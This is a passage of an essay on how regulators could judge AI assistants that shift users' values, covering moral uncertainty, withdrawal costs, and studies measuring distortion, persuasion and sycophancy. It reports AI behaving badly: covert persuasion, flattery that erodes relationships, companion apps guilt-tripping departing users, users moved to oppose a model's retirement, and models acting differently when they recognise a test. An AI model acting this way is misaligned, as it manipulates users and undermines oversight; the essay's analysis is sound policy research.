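One reply is to scale the views so that each has equal influence, whatever numbers its supporters choose. MacAskill and others have proposed ways to do this. With only two options, this becomes a vote weighted by credence. The original regulator would refuse by 0.8 to 0.2, and the new one would face a tie. The method stops fanatics from winning by exaggeration, but it also ignores real differences in how strongly views favour an option. The manipulation definition only slightly favours refusal (a cost of 0.9,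 against 1 for approval), yet it counts as much as a view on which approval is monstrous.

A simpler reply is that people should act on the view they find most credible, which avoids comparing units but makes the answer depend on how finely they divide the views. Under this rule, the original regulator would follow the manipulation definition and refuse, while the new head would follow the liberty definition and approve. But if the new head noticed that she held two versions of the liberty view, with a credence of 0.25 in each, manipulation at 0.3 would become her most credible view and she would have to refuse.

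The most useful reply for a regulator is to treat the problem as a negotiation. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that a person in moral doubt could imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credence, and could do what the delegates would agree on. Delegates for the distance definition might care a great deal about notifications at the hour of prayer and hardly at all about help with homework. They could drop their opposition to the certificate in exchange for a ban on the notifications. This doesn't require a common scale for comparing harms, because each side only has to rank the possible deals by its own standards. It works only if the regulator can attach conditions to a certificate. The number of delegates for each view also still depends on the credences.

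Governments also set exchange rates without a philosophical theory, as British regulators do when they assign a monetary value to preventing a death. A legislature could set a rate for changes in values too, which would make decisions consistent, but the priest would have no more reason to accept that rate than to accept the sister's definition.

### Mistakes that last

How much harm a mistake does also depends on how easily someone can correct it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a study of wilderness land, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that the chance to learn more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible step. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a cost-benefit guide, uses the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Once cleared, the forest is gone, but if the owner waits, research may show that it holds valuable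 genetic information. If the research finds nothing, the owner can still clear it. The *quasi-option value* is the gain from being able to decide later with better information, which an ordinary comparison of average benefits leaves out.

Suppose the assistant has a 5 per cent chance of doing harm, with *H* at 9 and *B* at 1. Approving has an expected cost of 0.45 and refusing for good has one of 0.95, so by the threshold formula the regulator should approve. But suppose a one-year trial with volunteers would reveal the truth. If everyone else waits for it, they lose a tenth of the benefits when the assistant is harmless, which is an expected cost of 0.095, and after that the regulator makes no mistake. Waiting is much the best choice, and the quasi-option value is 0.45 − 0.095, or 0.355. (This ignores any harm to the volunteers.)

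The result depends on the harm being permanent. If the regulator could approve the assistant now and withdraw it after a bad trial, limiting the harm to a tenth of its original size, the expected harm would be only 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045. Approving the assistant at once and monitoring it would then be better than waiting.

Waiting is valuable only if people learn something from it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. But regulators can learn much of what they want to know about an AI assistant only by watching people use it, which is a reason to prefer a small staged release to a complete halt. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance. A year-long trial can show how many users stop praying, but not whether that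 is a loss. Option value is therefore a good reason to pause to gather facts, but a much weaker reason to wait until people agree on a criterion for harm, which could take decades while the lost benefits accumulate.

Uncertainty about what people will want later can also create an option value, according to *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992). A forest may be worth keeping because our grandchildren might care about it more than anyone does now. But an AI assistant helps form the preferences of the people who later review it, whereas keeping a forest doesn't by itself make the grandchildren care about forests.

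People disagree about whether changed values can change back. A cleared forest may never return, whereas Anna could go to Mass next Sunday but doesn't want to. Her priest would say the loss is as permanent as any can be, because the change removed her only motive for reversing it. Her sister would say the choice is highly reversible, since Anna can revisit it every week.

If so many parishioners leave that the church closes and Anna's friends move away, she can't return to her old life even if she wants to. Her sister could regret that without believing in God, so they might agree on this narrower point. A regulator could therefore count it as a loss when people can no longer return to their old lives, and leave open whether they should. A refusal can also take away that option, as it might for the young man drawn to violence.

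### Taking a product away

A wrongful approval is harder to correct when users depend on the product, because they can suffer when it disappears. The best-known case is the companion app Replika. In February 2023, the month Italy acted against the app, its maker stopped its companions from engaging in erotic roleplay. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man named Butterworth who had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and had "married" it in the app. It began to turn him down early that February. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) summarises research in which users treated the change as their companion's death.

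Malgieri and Pasquale attribute users' distress to the Italian ban, but the report they cite describes users in crisis over sudden sexual rejection by their companion chatbot. It is therefore better evidence of what happens when a company alters a product than when a state removes one. A complete ban would plausibly hurt attached users at least as much.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and colleagues tried to measure the distress by comparing Reddit posts from before and after the Replika change. They found more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health after the change, and the effect was stronger than when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet ranked higher. People who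 post about their companions are probably more attached than most users, and the survey asked about a loss that hadn't happened. The findings show that withdrawal hurts some people badly, but they don't show how many people it hurts.

Let *W* be the cost of that distress, which users suffer whether or not the product was harming them. A regulator should then withdraw a product only when

*p* > (*B* + *W*) / (*B* + *H*)

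With *B* at 1, *H* at 9 and *W* at 2, the threshold is 30 per cent. An assistant with a 20 per cent chance of doing harm should not be released, but if it has been released and people depend on it, the regulator should leave it on the market. The formula therefore supports Malgieri and Pasquale's case for proof before release.

It also gives companies a reason to make leaving painful. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to end a conversation, such as by making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion. Attached users may also resist a model's withdrawal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that after OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, the backlash led it to bring back the older GPT-4o for paying users. One researcher quoted there considers it a safety concern in itself that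 a model can move its users to oppose its retirement.

A regulator who counted *W* in full would reward the companies whose users were most dependent. Ignoring *W* would be cruel to the users, who did nothing wrong. A better course is to make companies reduce it in advance. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) notes that no major companion platform has built a deliberate ending into its product. If a regulator required a gradual, planned ending as a condition of the certificate, and this cut *W* from 2 to 0.5, the threshold for withdrawal would fall to 15 per cent. The regulator could then withdraw the assistant with a 20 per cent chance of harm.

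### What people would do without the assistant

People who can't have the assistant still watch television, scroll through videos and talk to one another, all of which shape their values. The calculations so far leave this out, because they treat refusal as if it had no effect on users' values. When cable television reached villages in India, nobody asked the broadcasters to prove beforehand that its effect on values was safe. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster found in *The Power of TV* (2009) that after it arrived, women there became less likely to call wife-beating acceptable and less likely to prefer sons to daughters.

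So *H* should cover only the harm that the assistant adds. Suppose Anna would otherwise have spent her evenings watching videos by former believers, and that these would have done 4 of the 9 units of harm. The assistant then adds 5, and the threshold for refusing it rises from 10 per cent to 1/6, or about 17 per cent. But the regulator would have to judge rival assistants together. Otherwise each company could argue that a rival's assistant would have done the same harm anyway.

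Comparison with the present is also prone to status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and under 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. The customers with unreliable service were almost as likely to keep theirs.

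Bostrom and Ord propose a check, which they apply to the enhancement of human intelligence. If people say that changing something in either direction would be bad, they must explain why its present level is better than the levels nearby. Few of the possible levels can be better than those around them, so the burden of proof shifts to anyone who claims that the present one is.

Anna's priest objects to an assistant that lowers the importance people give to religion, but he would welcome one that raised it, so he passes the test. Her sister has the opposite preferences and also passes. A regulator who limits how far an assistant may move people's values in any direction, as Kanwal and Tran propose, fails the test and has to explain why people should stay near their present values.

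There are respectable reasons to prefer the status quo. Bostrom and Ord accept in principle that the drawbacks of a transition or the risk of a bad result can justify keeping things as they are, though they think neither argument succeeds against enhancing intelligence. Anna had built friendships around her parish, so she would lose something in a large change even if her new outlook were no worse. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, considers a further reason, that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. On that view, someone might prefer keeping Anna's parish to replacing it with an equally good secular club. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet the burden, and that their test is useful in fewer situations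 than they think.

A regulator could also object to who is changing the public's views. Bostrom and Ord discuss only whether the consequences of a change would be good, and they leave open that some ways of bringing it about might be wrong in themselves. Someone might not care where the public's religious views end up and still not want one company to shift them. The reversal test doesn't rule out that objection, but the objection also applies to a television network or a popular preacher.

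### How often precaution has been wrong

Critics of precaution often claim that regulators have raised many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner checked this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure and later science showed with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

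Four of the 88 passed: the American decision in 1971 to plant extra maize against a blight that did not return, the warning label the United States required on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, the slow approval of food irradiation, and the 1976 campaign against swine flu. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in about another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, the government had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the measure had created a new risk while reducing the old one.

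The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918, so President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, some of them died as a result, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but the head of the disease-control agency thought distribution would then take too long. His reasoning was sensible given what he knew, and the decision to vaccinate at once may have been right even though the alarm was false.

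Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their numbers support only the narrower claim that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. The 88 cases came from critics' complaints, not from a sample of all precautionary measures, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong. The test also counted cases with unsettled science against the critics. If a rule kept a product from being developed, that product would be unlikely to appear on such a list.

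Researchers studying drug approval have tried to count those missing products. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients fell by more than half after Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, and that patients lost more from the law than they gained. Critics answered that the decline had begun before the law and had happened in other countries too. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers can't examine drugs that were never made.

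Differences in health between Europe and the United States are hard to trace to their chemicals laws, even though Europe made companies supply data while the United States for decades mostly let them sell first. The same firms sell in both markets, people meet thousands of substances, and cancers can take decades to appear. For single substances, researchers can sometimes estimate the harm a delay caused, as the Mount Sinai researchers did for benzene. Differences in information show up much sooner. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15 per cent of American notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data. With an AI law, regulators could likewise find out within a year or two whether it had made companies produce better studies, long before anyone could tell whether it had protected people.

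A regulator couldn't take an error rate from any of these fields and apply it to value corruption. People agree on what counts as a benzene death or a missing drug, even though both are hard to count. Hansen and Tickner could call the swine flu alarm false because the epidemic never arrived. But if a regulator had refused to certify Anna's assistant, and researchers later proved that it would have led a million people to stop praying, the priest would call the refusal a success and the sister would call it a false alarm.

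The victims of one mistake are also more likely to complain than the victims of the other. When a drug harms patients, their families complain, but patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it could have saved them. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to refuse too often. With an assistant that changes its users' values, an official who wanted to avoid complaints would approve. Users disappointed by a refusal will protest, as users of GPT-4o did when OpenAI replaced it, while the users whom an approved assistant corrupts will mostly be satisfied with it.

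## What can be measured, and who can measure it

Satisfied users don't complain, so someone has to look for the harm, and whoever carries the burden of proof needs a realistic way to meet it. A legislature therefore needs to know what can be proved before it decides who must prove it. If a law let a company release an assistant only after proving that it would never corrupt anyone's values, the law would amount to a ban, because no study could prove that. If a regulator could instead withdraw the assistant only after proving that it had corrupted a particular user's values, the regulator would have to know how those values would have developed otherwise. Nobody knows that, so in practice the law would not restrain the company.

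### One and a half million conversations

The largest relevant study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), examined 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that were not authentically their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the study mostly rated the *potential* for distortion. For value judgments, this potential exists when a user hands moral decisions over to the AI.

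Claude models classified the conversations without anyone reading them. A small model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, a conversation is rated "none" if the AI offers several perspectives and helps users work out what they think. It is mild if users occasionally ask for the AI's opinion, and moderate if they regularly let it decide what is right or wrong. It is severe if they systematically outsource their moral judgment, for example by asking more than 40 times whether they are a good person. It doesn't count if the AI agrees with a judgment the user has made, but it does if the AI volunteers its own verdict on a third person's character.

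Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality was the most common kind of severe case, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgments was rarer, but occurred in more than one in 10,000. In the moderate and severe cases involving values, users nearly always asked the assistant for its judgment, typically of a partner or relative. The assistant would call the person "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected.

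The rate depended heavily on the topic and on how severe a case had to be to count. With moderate cases included, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some potential for distortion, against less than 1 per cent of those about software. From the same data, a company could truthfully report "fewer than one in a thousand" and a critic "about one in twelve when people ask about their relationships".

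To see how the rates had changed, Sharma and colleagues rated over 500,000 older conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it continued gradually for months. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or different people may have started leaving feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

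Users also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, report a similar result from an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could move belief in both directions, and the people it misled rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI than the people it corrected. A company's high satisfaction scores are therefore very weak evidence that its system is safe. Claude's users did give much lower ratings when they regretted acting on its advice, but the scores help only once users have noticed that something went wrong.

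### What the ratings leave out

All of Anna's conversations would have got the lowest rating, because her assistant's even-handed answers match what the rating instructions describe as good behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also looked at one conversation at a time, so they could not have seen a change that took place over six months of ordinary evening conversations.

The researchers did look for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent, but they found no distorted value judgments. A distorted judgment would count only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, and the researchers had no confirmed example to test their method on. They warn that people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before noticing. The absence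 of detected cases therefore gives Anna's priest little reassurance, and since Anna is content, it doesn't support his view either.

Sharma and colleagues also assume that people's values are authentic only if they discover them for themselves, a view they link to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Anna's sister would agree, but her priest believes that Anna received her values from the Church and that obedience to a wiser authority can be a virtue. If Miss Skinner had been a chatbot, Mary Allcard's promise to treat her voice as the voice of God would have received the highest severity rating. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference can be harmless, as when a patient trusts a doctor, which is one reason they measure only potential. Some of the conversations they count may therefore involve people sensibly asking for advice.

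### Experiments on persuasion

Transcripts can't show what would have happened without the assistant, but randomised experiments can. The one closest to everyday use is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

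This is the best evidence so far that assistants do little to change people's views in ordinary use. However, the chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, which may not have been often, whereas Anna asked about God most evenings. Very small effects also require large samples to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, researchers would need about 13,600 people in each group, or fewer if they adjusted for people's initial views. A shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million users would still amount to a million people.

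AI is very good at persuading people who sit down for a conversation with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in 18,978 text conversations. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

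When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity test, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to give. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone permanently. But an assistant that someone talks to every evening can keep renewing its effect, and none of these experiments followed people through six months of daily conversations.

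How the AI persuaded people matters for the definition of manipulation. It lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied only relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken the effect. An audit that looks for covert techniques could therefore pass an assistant that changes minds as effectively as a skilled persuader.

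Changing minds with facts is arguably what an honest assistant should do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion from manipulation much as the European Commission does, by whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject. This distinction is sound in principle, but a regulator can't assume that users inspected the reasons just because they had the chance. Hardly anyone can inspect 37 claims in 15 minutes. Participants in the debating study could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. A regulator can at least require accuracy. Costello and colleagues found that simply instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far less able to promote conspiracy theories.

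Flattery from an AI can affect how people see their relationships. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI for eight rounds. Those given a *sycophantic* AI, one that took their side, rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those given a more neutral AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the finding in its title on several studies, including one with 12 sessions over three weeks.

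*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested whether warning users, a remedy a citizens' panel might try, reduces such effects. About 2,800 people talked through a dispute with a flattering AI. Some saw a banner that warned of the flattery, and others saw one that also described the harm it can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

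Results for one assistant may not hold for another. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. So a company could not rely on a rival's favorable result, and might have to repeat the test for its own next version.

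### Changed opinions and changed values

Most of these experiments measured opinions rather than values. Sharma and colleagues describe values as deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, and someone can change their mind about a tax without changing their values.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim to go further in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three people recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. The harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people analysed who had also given lenient ratings, the average of those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4,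 and to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of scenarios that participants had not discussed in moral terms hardly changed.

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. A harder problem is that people rated the same scenarios they had just discussed. They had changed their minds about the manager, but perhaps not about favouritism in general. Their views on how much to punish such people barely moved. Better evidence of changed values would come from cases the chatbot never mentioned, or from how people behaved months later.

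By that standard Anna's case looks clear, because she changed how she spends her Sundays. But her sister could argue that Anna's values never changed, because she always wanted to worship God if there was one and has only changed her opinion on whether there is. The priest would answer that faith is a commitment, and that Anna has given it up. A researcher would have to take a side before classifying Anna's case.

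### How much evidence shows that nothing happened

Suppose the regulator and the company agree on what to count, and the company must show that it almost never happens. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 independent users is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. A company that finds no cases among 3,000 users can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. In general, finding no cases among *n* users puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 users with no cases. Having 3,000 conversations with 100 people gives much weaker evidence than checking 3,000 users, because conversations with the same person are not independent.

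A company with millions of users can check that many cases, but the limit holds only if the rater makes no mistakes. A rater who misses half the real cases doubles the limit, to one in 500. False alarms are a bigger problem. A rater who wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless cases will flag about 30 of the 3,000 even if the assistant is safe. If the true rate of harm is one in 1,000, there will be three real cases among about 33 flags. More data won't help unless the company knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If that rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent, and the rater flags 1.1 per cent of all cases, the assistant could be harmless or could harm one user in 500.

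The Claude study shows how hard it is to know the error rate. To check the model's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. That supports broad comparisons between topics, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure rare errors. If the model wrongly rated as severe just one in 150 of the harmless conversations left after the first screening, those mistakes would account for about 730 of the roughly 1,140 conversations rated as having severe potential to distort reality. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise.

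People could reread the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, as long as they agreed on what they were looking for. Suppose the priest and the sister each review the same 1,000 conversations about religion. The priest flags 100 in which a believer ended up in doubt. The sister flags 20 others, in which the assistant talked somebody out of reasonable doubts. They agree on 880 conversations, or 88 per cent, but they don't agree on a single case of corruption. Training the raters would improve their agreement only by teaching them both the same definition.

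A company also can't find zero cases of an event that happens without its assistant. If 4 per cent of churchgoers stop attending in an ordinary year, the company has to compare its users with people who don't have the assistant. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that an assistant with no effect on attendance adds less than one lapsed churchgoer per 1,000, it would need about 475,000 churchgoers in each group. A legislature that demanded this would in effect ban every assistant except those of the largest companies. To rule out an increase of one in 100 instead, the company would need about 4,750 in each group.

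### Who has the records

AI companies own the most useful records. Logs of ordinary use matter especially because AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Outsiders mostly rely on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people shared in return for free use of a chatbot. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) says it is probably the best public dataset, but that its users don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes a version with about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date.

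A later version is larger, but it can't show how a person changes. It identifies users only by a scrambled form of their internet address, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats its own findings about individual users with caution. After the researchers removed addresses that many people probably shared, they had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. That is an average of fewer than one and a half conversations per address, too few to trace someone's evenings over six months.

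Public bodies can still run experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in two years, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Such studies can show how an assistant is able to influence volunteers, but measuring how often it does the same to its ordinary users requires the logs. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that such experiments haven't translated into persuasion in the real world, since any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology and nobody has seen it working. That argument is fair for elections, where campaigns and results are public, but much weaker for private conversations about God, because outsiders would have no way to see whether those conversations were changing people.

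This imbalance is the strongest practical reason to place the burden on the company. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why this can lead companies to disclose what they know without being ordered to. Suppose three companies know that their assistants manipulate users in 1, 5 and 9 of every 10,000 conversations, respectively. If the regulator has to prove harm, all three can keep quiet. But if the regulator assumes that a silent company has the average rate of 5, the company with a rate of 1 gains by publishing its figure. The average of the other two is then 7, so the company with a rate of 5 publishes too, and everyone can infer that the silent company's rate is 9.

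The argument assumes that each company knows its rate and can prove it, and that all three mean the same thing by "manipulate". If companies may choose their own definitions, the company with a rate of 9 will look for a definition that lowers it to 1. It could count only severe cases, leave out conversations about relationships, or run several studies and publish the most flattering. Putting the burden of proof on the better-informed party is therefore much less useful if that party also designs the measure.

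Sharma and colleagues deserve credit for publishing results that don't flatter Anthropic, where two of the four worked, and for including their full rating instructions so that others could apply them to other assistants. But a Claude model rated Claude's conversations, and outsiders couldn't repeat the work on the same data. Another company with the same freedom could have reported only that severe cases are rare.

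It would be better if the company supplied the data and paid for the analysis, but somebody else chose the measure in advance. The Claude study suggests that this is technically possible without handing over private conversations, because its software gave the researchers counts and summaries. A regulator could send the company the priest's definition and the sister's, have it run both on the same random sample under supervision, and get back two numbers. Following people over months would be more intrusive. It would need volunteers who agreed to share their records and answer surveys, and Anna might not want anyone studying her late-night questions about God.

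### Access for outside assessors

Outside evaluators gained more access late in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

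An assessor inside the company can ask for evidence that the company didn't think to offer, or preferred not to. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's risk report showed why this matters, since examples missing from the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker. But these agreements are voluntary, with assessors the companies accepted, and METR's published assessments have concerned catastrophic risks and the automation of AI research. Studying how an assistant affects its users' values would take different records and skills, including those of psychologists and statisticians who can run long trials.

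Access granted by law would also change which burdens of proof are realistic. At present, a regulator who had to prove how often an assistant manipulates people would usually fail for lack of data, unless a court ordered disclosure. If the regulator's assessors could choose a sample of the logs and run their own measures on it, a legislature could fairly place that burden on the regulator. It could also place the burden on the company, because the assessors could check the company's answer.
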